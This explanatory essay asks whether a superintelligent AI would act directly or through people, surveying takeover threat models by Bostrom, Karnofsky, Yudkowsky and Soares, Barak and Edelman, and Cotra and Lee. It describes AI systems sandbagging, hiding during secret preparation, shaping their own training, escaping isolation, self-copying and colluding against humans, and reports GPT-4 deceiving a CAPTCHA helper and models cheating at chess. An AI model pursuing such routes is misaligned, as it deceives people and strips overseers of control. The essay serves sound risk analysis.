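# Would a superintelligent AI determine events directly, or only by acting through people?

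## What it means to act directly or through people

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, from physics to salesmanship. Nobody has built one yet. Some researchers fear that if somebody does, the result could be an AI takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot take it back. Others find this far-fetched, and the two groups often disagree about how a plan made inside a computer would become an event outside it. Something outside the computer has to move, and either the AI moves it or a person does.

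The fear usually concerns a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Definitions differ a little on whose wishes count. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) compares an AI's goals with what people widely want from AI, such as honesty and helpfulness. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. Neither definition requires malice. The worry is that money and staying switched on help with almost any aim. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to keep itself running.

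Scientific and official documents more often speak of "loss of control". In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the phrase covers both AI systems actively undermining control measures and people passively ceding control. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), uses "takeover" only for systems that actively seize power. A definition based on outcome covers both cases, which seems wise because power that people gave up over ten years might be as hard to get back as power that an AI seized overnight. The distinction between active and passive is also different from the distinction between acting directly and acting through people. An AI that persuades a technician to turn off a monitor is actively undermining control, but it is acting entirely through a person.

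According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), writers on the subject often don't explain what control is or what exactly people would lose. A threat model supplies these details by setting out explicitly how a harm could come about: who acts, by what steps, with what abilities, and where somebody could stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among the key gaps in the evidence on loss of control. Whether an AI acts directly or through people mainly affects where somebody could stop it, because any person the AI needs might refuse.

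### The people in between

An AI acts directly when it brings about a change without any person having to agree to that step. When it needs someone's decision or labour, that person is a human intermediary. The term covers people in very different positions.

Some people take an AI's advice but hold the power to decide. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reported on a San Francisco shop whose staff had an AI manager running on Anthropic's Claude models. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, the AI manager, Luna, repeatedly warned an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and then recommended dismissal. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, although Perrigo's headline gives the impression that the AI acted alone. Luna was therefore an adviser in the dismissal, meaning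 a person or AI that informs or recommends but does not hold the power to decide.

A gatekeeper has the narrower job of letting a step through or stopping it by refusing. One example is a bank clerk who must confirm a large transfer. The clerk did not think of the transfer, does not gain from it, and may have only a vague idea what the money is for.

Workers may know even less. On the website RentAHuman, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) hire people for physical jobs. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an agent searches human profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays the person afterwards. The jobs are small so far, such as checking that a shop's address exists. By the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people signed up within weeks of the launch. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor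 tasks* reports a little over 11,000 job ads, and describes an agent that helped to run a convention and paid a human to deliver beer when supplies were low. The two counts may come from different months, but with so many more people than jobs, one person's refusal would hardly hinder an agent.

Other workers help because an AI has deceived them. Ngo and colleagues cite an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It asked a human for help, claiming to have a visual impairment. The helper could have refused, but didn't have accurate information on which to base that decision.

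An official may also delegate to an AI decisions that a person used to make. Nobody then has to agree to each decision, so each one counts as direct action, even though the official could still end the arrangement. Job titles are a poor guide to how much has been delegated. Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, credited Albania's AI minister, Diella, with presenting a new model of centralised public purchasing. But when Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced the same model, he stressed that technology would support every link in the process while the decisions remained human, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026). If that promise holds, Diella is an adviser despite the title. Conversely, an official who signs whatever the software recommends keeps formal authority (the recognised right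 to decide) but loses real authority (effective control over the decision), and this can happen without any announcement.

The people who keep power stations, data centres and chip factories running are not consulted at all. They aren't asked to take any particular step that they could refuse, and one technician's resignation would change nothing. Together they could halt any AI that depends on them, but cutting the electricity would also halt hospitals.

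### A bridge, step by step

A harmless project shows how these people's roles relate. Suppose a town asks an AI to shorten journeys across its river, and the AI's analysis favours a new road bridge.

| Step | What the AI can do unaided | Who could refuse | Kind of intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Study traffic data, write the case for a bridge | The councillors, who must vote for it | Decision-makers taking advice |
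| Money | Prepare the loan application | The town treasurer, the lender | Gatekeepers |
| Design | Choose the type of bridge, calculate loads, draw the plans | The licensed engineer, who must sign the drawings | Gatekeeper |
| Land and permits | Fill in the forms | The landowners on both banks, the planning office, the river authority | Gatekeepers |
| Contract | Compare the bids | The procurement officer | Decision-maker, who might delegate |
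| Construction | Order materials, schedule the work | The contractor, crane operators, welders and divers | Paid workers |
| Opening | Analyse readings from load sensors | The safety inspector | Gatekeeper |
| Throughout | Nothing | The staff of the grid, the data centre and the chip factories | People who keep things running |

An AI building a bridge acts directly when it calculates the loads and through people when it applies for planning permission. How directly it builds the bridge as a whole depends on how many steps still need somebody's agreement. That number can fall without the AI becoming more intelligent or using robots for the construction. For example, if the council grants a standing budget for road projects and the procurement officer lets the AI pick the winning bid, people lose several chances to refuse.

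An AI with money of its own could do without the councillors and the lender. It might buy a field with a stream in it and order a footbridge from a manufacturer, who would have little reason to ask about the customer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that existing agents have earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. An AI could also break into the planning office's computers and issue the permit itself. It would then have got round a gatekeeper by direct action, and the welders who relied on the forged permit would be deceived workers. Machines that could pour concrete and set steel would replace the welders as well. The people in the table's bottom row would be the hardest to do without, since the machines need electricity and spare parts, and people make both.

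Counting possible refusals is not enough, because some have more effect than others. The contractor can replace a welder who walks off the site, but has no other authority to ask if the river authority says no. It also matters what each person can see. The inspector checks whether the bridge will bear its load, but it isn't her job to ask why the AI favoured that stretch of river. If the AI had another use for a road there, a dozen people could have stopped the project, and perhaps none of them would have had grounds to.

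The timing of human involvement also matters, and engineers have decades of practice with it. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded levels of automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The aviation safety site SKYbrary reproduces a similar scale. At level four the computer recommends one way to do a task. At level five it carries out the recommendation if a human approves, at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead, and at level seven it acts and informs the human. At level six, unlike level five, the computer therefore acts even if the human says nothing.

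Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, for the most autonomous agents, observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision and separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. This is surely right for a system that stays within its design, and it means developers can largely decide how directly such a system acts. A misaligned system might not stay within its design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an AI's access, the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, the actions it is authorised to take. Approval rules limit permissions, so they protect people only as long as the AI cannot find access that nobody meant to give it.

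### Two sketches of a takeover

Ngo and colleagues briefly describe two threat models towards opposite ends of this range. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of real-world thinking tasks.

In the sketch about assisted decision-making, misaligned AGIs work as personal assistants who manipulate their users emotionally and feed them biased information. The users delegate more and more important tasks to them, including the design of more advanced AGIs, until the assistants effectively control large corporations or other influential organisations. The assistants gain this control without breaking into any system, because people make the decisions or choose to hand them over, and each handover may seem sensible at the time.

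In the sketch about weapons development, AGIs design weapons more powerful than any humans have, gain access to factories that can make them, and use them to extort or attack humans. The crucial work is technical, and most people learn of the plan too late to refuse.

Ngo and colleagues give an early piece of evidence for each sketch. Many users of the chatbot Replika have felt romantic attachment to it, and researchers once repurposed a drug-development AI to design toxins. Neither example comes close to showing that an AI could take control of a corporation or that anyone would make and use a weapon it designed. But Ngo and colleagues present the sketches only as illustrations. They argue that deploying power-seeking AGIs would be an unacceptable risk even if nobody could identify a specific path by which such systems would gain power, since highly intelligent agents should be very effective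 at reaching their goals. A doubter can fairly reply that the whole dispute is about the path, because the path determines whether people could get in the way.

The two sketches also overlap. The AGIs with the weapon designs get into the factories by hacking or persuasion, and if they use persuasion, they rely on a person, such as a manager, to let them in. The assistants eventually design their own successors, which may need people less. The sketches differ mainly in pace and numbers. Ngo and colleagues place the weapons sketch close to early scenarios by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, in which a few misaligned AGIs rapidly invent groundbreaking technology. They report that many other researchers worry mainly about a gradual erosion of human control, with millions or billions of AI copies at work across society. People would then have years to object, though no obvious moment to do so.

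### Three positions

Some people think that a superintelligence could take every important step directly, through computers, money, laboratories and machines, so human refusals would not stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers" is a well-known description of the abilities this would require. Others think that it would need people to approve and carry out its plans, and so people would remain in charge. Still others agree that it would depend on people but don't find this reassuring, because an AI that could steer enough human decisions would have control without acting directly.

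Much of this disagreement is about facts. Direct action requires AI systems that can get money, break into computers, run laboratories and operate machines without anyone's consent, and researchers can check how much of this they can already do. Those who trust in human refusal assume that people in power often disregard expert advice, even when it is good. The history of experts in policy and of advisers close to rulers can help test that assumption. An AI adviser might have more influence than a human one because it is more persuasive and always available, or less because its audience distrusts it for being a machine.

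An AI might stop needing people as it became more capable. Bales separates power over people, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, from power to do things, and treats control of human labour as one way of getting things done. A weak AI could not gain such control, while a very strong one might have little use for it, being better at the work itself and having little to fear from human resistance. Bales calls the range between them the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists, since any system able to dominate people might already have stopped needing them. An AI inside the zone would not have to use force. People might retaliate with the help of other AI systems, and paying them could be cheaper and safer. Bales also notes that an AI might be capable enough in some areas to seize power but weak enough in others to keep needing human labour. For example, a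 system that could break into any network but could not repair a turbine would still need people to do the repairs.

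## The case that it could act directly

People who think a superintelligence could act directly usually accept that it would depend on humans at first. They argue that it could lose this dependence quickly, and that few people would understand what was happening in time to refuse to help. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version of the argument. Holden Karnofsky's blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that even AIs no smarter than people could do this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents the argument partly as a story. Bostrom and Karnofsky both set aside why an AI might want power while they consider whether it could get it.

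### From intelligence to power

Bostrom argues that human brains have only slightly more faculties than those of other species, but that this difference lets each generation add to what the last one knew, which has led to spaceflight and hydrogen bombs. Something far more intelligent could build up knowledge and invent technology much faster. Bostrom thinks the gap between a superintelligence and humans would be like the gap between an average person and a beetle, not the gap between a genius and an average person.

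The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without any such gain in power. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, includes a passage from Davis's review in which he asks whether an AI might be to humans as an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have far larger brains, but they don't rule over mice. A participant in the group added that humans 20,000 years ago could do very little of what modern people can, mostly because of differences in culture. These points weaken the comparison with evolution more than they weaken the conclusion, because an AI could learn from most of what people have written, and its copies could share whatever they found out.

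In *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter to an AI seeking power: improving AI systems (including itself), planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. Each counts as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Manipulation is the only one that works entirely through people, though money is also of little use unless people are willing to sell the AI what it needs. An AI wouldn't need all six at the start, because one that was good enough at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked.

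His takeover scenario has four phases. At first, human programmers do most of the work of building the AI. Then it becomes better than they are at designing AI, and each improvement helps it make the next one faster. In the third phase it prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative and less able than it is. If its makers have kept it on an isolated computer, it hacks its way out or persuades somebody to connect it. Yudkowsky had explored this kind of persuasion in role-play. By the fourth phase it is strong enough to stop hiding. It might attack with a weapon it has prepared, or just build on such a scale that humans lose their habitat. At that point it doesn't need anyone's agreement, so the case that it could act directly depends on what happens during the secret preparation.

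### Computers, copies and money

An AI can run on any suitable computer, whoever owns it. Karnofsky points out that customers can rent server time without turning up in person, and thinks security holes are common enough that reasonably competent people can find many of them. Evaluators now measure how well AI systems can break into defended networks. An AI that can do this could gain control of its first computers without anyone's permission.

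The AI could then make copies of itself. Karnofsky estimates how many, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computers that trained it could then run it for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and around 6% of the world's working-age population. Both inputs are very uncertain. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million copies, which would still be a large secret workforce.

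The copies could earn money as software engineers, scientists or financial traders, and use it to rent more computers to run more copies. They could also research how to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky imagines a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one, without assuming that any single AI is cleverer than an able person. He compares this to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would presumably find that worrying even though the attackers had no bodies on Earth.

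People could respond by switching off the computers, which Karnofsky grants would make things harder for the AIs. He says they would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories safely. They might hide one inside a company's own data centre by faking normal work, have a human ally buy the land, or make a deal with a government. A headquarters could keep growing until people hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Keeping the number of AIs low might not help much either, because anyone who can rent enough computing power can create more.

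Karnofsky's argument openly makes a large assumption, that the AIs cooperate with each other against humans. If half of the 300 million copies worked for their owners and reported what the others were doing, the numbers would no longer favour a takeover. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power wouldn't help if AIs collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate. That is true, but it leaves open how likely those conditions are.

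### Technology and machines

An AI with money and many copies of itself would still depend on whoever runs the power stations, so the next step in the argument is technology that the AI designs itself. Bostrom retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI works out how to design useful molecules, has commercial laboratories make them, and pays, blackmails or fools one person into combining them. This produces a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Bostrom offers the details only as an illustration. His main point is that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", so a single accomplice might be enough to help it build its own means of acting physically.

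In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that the technologies in their story are speculative, but they think it is a safer prediction that a superintelligence's technology would come close to the limits of what is physically possible. Living cells are some evidence that very small machines can copy themselves, but not that an AI could design a new kind quickly, or that it would succeed before somebody investigated what the laboratory was doing.

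AI could also take a less exotic route, through mines, factories and robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra calls the result "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI that could keep growing its own population after every human had died. It would have to repair its power plants, mine quartz, turn the quartz into chips and build the robots that did all this. Once it could, the people in the bottom row of the bridge table, who keep the grid and the chip factories running, could no longer stop it by walking out.

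Cotra acknowledges that self-sufficiency is a demanding standard. An AI would have to meet it to wipe out humanity and survive, but not merely to take control, because it could keep people working.

### Where the stories use people

The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows Sable, an AI made by a fictional company, Galvanic. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes many of the main passages and compares the book with a video version. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 specialised chips for sixteen hours to work on mathematics problems, and in that time Sable does as much thinking as a human would in about fourteen thousand years. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. Galvanic will train Sable further on its answers, so Sable arranges its thoughts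 so that the training strengthens the ones it wants to keep.

Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic's systems and replace a smaller model the company is preparing with their own version. Sable also builds a specialist in biomedicine, and a global pandemic follows. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review that finds the book's argument urgent but not well developed, describes the disease as an engineered form of cancer whose first targets are AI researchers.

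Sable takes some of these steps directly, such as the break-in. But it relies on Galvanic's engineers to train it and to prepare the smaller model, and they cooperate because they don't know what they are helping with. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI could also get help outside the company by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking". They compare it to a crime boss who runs an empire from prison, and suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, and no robots. Bostrom's scenario also includes an accomplice, and Karnofsky's includes allies who sign the leases for the AIs.

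The help these writers describe could come from almost anyone, whereas a bridge in a particular town needs approval from that town's planning office. So they have not conceded the point to those who trust people to refuse. Suppose 99% of people would refuse a suspicious request, and an AI asked a thousand of them, each deciding independently. The chance that all thousand refused would be about 1 in 23,000. But asking that many people is risky too. If one in a hundred of those who refused told the police, there would be about ten reports. An AI that needs only one person must either choose that person well or make the request look ordinary, and the second seems quite feasible when AI agents already pay strangers to run errands.

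Yudkowsky and Soares also regard the slow middle of their story as optional. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped straight to superintelligence. That version would remove most of the human helpers, but it would depend more on a rapid leap in ability, which is one of the things skeptics doubt.

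### Why they won't name the route

None of these writers will commit to the exact sequence of steps a doubter may ask for. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that every detail in a story about the future is another chance for the story to be wrong, and that ten or a hundred stories with the same ending would have been more convincing than one. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could, so a plan humans can think of shows only the least it could do.

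Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know what moves Garry Kasparov would make against a lesser grandmaster but expected Kasparov to win. He and Soares make the same point about Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Predicting Stockfish's moves would require playing as well as it does, but anyone can predict that they will lose to it. Yudkowsky also describes a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive.

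This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an unpredictable plan must be an unlikely one, but it doesn't establish that a winning plan exists. Yudkowsky says he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough, and knows the city. He also has to know that there is a road. If the airport were on an island with no bridge, an excellent driver would do no better than a poor one. A chess player starts with as many pieces as the opponent and has a known way to win, while an AI in a data centre might start with almost nothing but the ability to think. Whether it could get from there to decisive power depends on facts about security, laboratories and machines that the chess argument leaves out.

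In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested how much a bad starting position matters by playing the chess program Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. The blogger, an amateur, had an estimated rating of about 1100, against roughly 3549 for Stockfish, which implied a one-in-1.3-million chance of winning on equal terms. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mainly by avoiding blunders and trading pieces whenever possible. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, the games were about even. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about fifty games to win one. The blogger concludes that there is some disadvantage intelligence can't make up for, though nobody knows what it would be in a conflict with an AI.

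Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives results for a later engine, a version of Leela trained to play a rook down. In games with three minutes per player and two extra seconds per move, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. In slow games of ninety minutes per player, it also won more than it lost, but against far weaker opponents, and its performance was about 600 rating points lower. So an engine trained to play from behind can overcome a disadvantage that would otherwise be serious, and people defend an advantage much better when they have time to think. If any of this carries over to AI takeover, a fast conflict would be more dangerous than a slow one.

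The world differs from chess in ways that help both sides. titotal thinks that secrets, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent party, but that humans could have every army on Earth while the AI still relied on them for electricity. A commenter replied that a superintelligence would hide the conflict until it was sure of winning. An AI might also ignore the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that when Palisade Research told several AI models to beat Stockfish, some cheated, including OpenAI's o1-preview. Cheating gives an AI more ways to win, but it also makes chess a poorer guide, because Kasparov's victory is easy to predict only if everyone follows the rules.

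### Slow experiments and slow factories

The main objection to direct action is that thinking is only part of inventing anything. Somebody also has to test the design and build the factory, and a smarter inventor doesn't make either much faster. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this limit in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, but no vehicle could cut it below the hour spent shopping. Similarly, if thinking takes up nine-tenths of a research project's time and experiments take up the rest, infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times as fast.

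They reply that a clever enough researcher would need fewer experiments and design quicker ones. It could find answers in existing data, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its guesses turns out to be right. They note that engineers already plan more when tests are expensive. Programmers try things constantly, while the builders of space probes spend years getting the design right before launch. Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured, so careful thinkers had good reason to accept it before the eclipse observations of 1919.

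The Human Genome Project is a weaker example than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, because it finished only two years ahead of a fifteen-year plan. Their stronger evidence is that improved methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years. Einstein is also a mixed example. Thought alone can settle which of two theories fits the orbit of Mercury, but it can't establish whether a newly designed molecule will be stable in a beaker if nobody has measured anything similar. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the need for data may constrain how quickly an AI acts, and claim only that the constraint is much weaker than it seems.

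How much experiments and construction would slow an AI probably varies a great deal by field. Experiments in AI research use computing power instead of laboratory animals or concrete. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the objection that a large number of AIs doing research would soon be waiting for computer time, and argues that there is a good chance this wouldn't slow them until a late stage. An AI could therefore improve itself quickly while construction stayed slow, and might become superintelligent long before it had any factories.

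Lee thinks the factories would take decades. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is fifty years. In Cotra and Lee, he describes seeing small delivery robots at a university. They appeared ready to spread everywhere, but six years later they were still far from doing so, although the company had grown a lot. He also says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who know which setting keeps a particular machine from going wrong.

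Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. She argues that companies have good reason to train AI on what those workers know, because chip production is limiting the whole industry, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. She thinks the robots' main shortcoming is their control software, which could improve quickly. Lee puts more weight on clumsy hands, breakdowns and repair costs. Cotra also doesn't rule out that superintelligent systems would bypass the robots by directing laboratory work on small self-replicating machines, in which case Lee's experience with delivery robots would have little relevance.

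Lee and Cotra come closer to agreeing about an intermediate stage, in which an AI directs people with cameras and earpieces to do the physical work that robots can't. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. Cotra suggests that it might take only thousands of people alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the work would be spread across many places, from mines in Chile to telephone poles. He hopes that the workers would refuse to go along with it.

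## The case that people would remain in charge

Lee's hope that workers would refuse is part of a wider view that an AI would have to act through people and institutions, which would restrain it. Someone can hold this view and still expect AI to become very capable. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), expected AI to overtake people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science over the next few decades. They also accepted, for the sake of argument, that somebody might build an AI able to carry out plans lasting years, but they doubted that it would defeat people who had powerful AI tools of their own.

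To show why AI tools matter, Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run and staffed entirely by AI. The all-AI company might write no better software than its rival, because both have AI programmers. It would have to win through better leadership, and Barak and Edelman see little reason to expect that.

### Short-term and long-term goals

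In Barak and Edelman's terms, a goal is short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. One of their examples is designing a bridge that carries a given amount of traffic at the lowest cost. Engineers can test the design before building the bridge, even if it may have to stand for a century. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over the next decade, calls for a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until the company has tried it. Taking over the world is also a long-term goal. It might involve founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories.

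An AI with only short-term goals could still drive a car or trade shares. Barak and Edelman argue that people could get most of the benefits of AI from such systems and use them to guard against any AI with long-term goals. For example, AI could help programmers prove mathematically that important software is secure, which would protect it from human criminals as well as from AI. To take control, an AI with long-term goals would then have to be much more powerful than all the systems without them.

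Barak and Edelman doubt that a superintelligent AI would be in charge, because they think intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to plan. A weather forecaster with a large computer can predict tomorrow's weather far better than somebody who knows only what is usual for the date, but has hardly any advantage for a day three months away. Barak and Edelman expect the same of companies and countries, which contain many people whose choices are hard to predict, so that far enough ahead a brilliant planner would do no better than a competent person with a rule of thumb.

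Barak and Edelman describe two ways a company might use AI to make decisions. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human executives can follow the reasoning and later check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive would choose a strategy with no short explanation and no early results, like a chess program that gives up its queen for reasons only a vast tree of possible moves could explain. The board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman think that boards would be unlikely to do so, and that such a strategy would have little value anyway because the world is less predictable than chess.

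This argument works best against elaborate plans. A forecaster can't change the weather, but an AI could monitor its plan and adjust it, as Yudkowsky's friend could take another route if a road to the airport were closed. The plan might also be simple. Money and computers are useful in almost any future, and an AI could get them through a series of short tasks, including hacking, at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. One reader commented under the essay that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that worked, so general doubts about such strategies can't rule that out.

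Barak and Edelman answer that people would have other AI systems watching for this. Much then depends on whether those systems would help people, because in Karnofsky's scenario AIs cooperate with each other against humans. Barak and Edelman think an AI trained on short tasks would have no long-term goal to conspire about. Their example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that learned to predict the next word of a text. If it had been maximizing its total score over a long passage, it could have written "blah" again and again, because after about ten repetitions the next word is easy to predict, but it didn't. They accept that a system might acquire long-term goals by accident, but think developers could avoid that more easily than they could give a long-term planner the right goals. GPT-3 is weak evidence about today's agents, though, because companies now reward agents for completing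 whole tasks and not just for predicting the next word.

### Swedish mayors and doctors

Barak and Edelman also look at who holds power today. They use a study by Dal Bó and colleagues that reports the average scores of Swedish men in various occupations on the army's entrance tests. The average for all men is about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
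|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average. Mayors and members of parliament score well below that level. They also score lower than doctors, whose decisions usually concern the shorter term. The heads of large companies score lower than doctors too, though they earn three times as much.

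These figures are good evidence that Swedish voters and companies don't simply give power to the cleverest person available, so cleverness alone probably wouldn't get an AI appointed to anything. But the figures don't measure how much intelligence helps a leader. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, so doctors would have high scores even if medicine took no more intelligence than running a town. Voters choose from the people who join parties and stand for election, and they may prefer a candidate who is likeable or grew up nearby. Measuring how much intelligence helps a mayor would require comparing similar towns with cleverer and less clever mayors to see which did better.

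Barak and Edelman partly anticipate this in a footnote. They suggest that if cleverer chief executives made companies more successful, companies would already be hiring them, given how much they pay. But they also say that it can be hard to tell whether a chief executive succeeded or failed, even in hindsight, and a board can't reliably hire good leaders if it can't recognise them. Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the company, from 5.8 to 6.7. Running a large company presumably involves longer plans and more people, which is where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help least. Large companies may get cleverer applicants just because they pay more, but the pattern doesn't support the theory.

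The army's test also has a ceiling. It gives scores from 1 to 9, so no occupation could have averaged 11, which would be three standard deviations above the mean. A better test would still cover only the human range. Comparing a mayor who scores 6 with one who scores 7 doesn't show what a superintelligence could do, just as comparing fast runners with slow ones wouldn't show what a car could do.

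### Longer tasks since 2022

When Barak and Edelman wrote their essay, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. They argued that it should struggle with long tasks because, if every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk at each step, a system starting its training would get through 20 steps about 36% of the time but 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time, so on long tasks it would rarely have a success to learn from.

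AI has since become much better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with the "time horizon", which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI systems attempt the same ones. The horizon measures how long a person would need, so a system with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

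Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, and that the update found some abilities were still improving exponentially. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow from twelve hours to 2,000, roughly a working year, in about two and a half years.

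Other analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems progressed from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. That easier progress ended at about 30 minutes, so it can't explain the growth from 5 hours to 12.

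It is less certain how well the horizons carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work would be only about 20 months behind. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. From June to October, the horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

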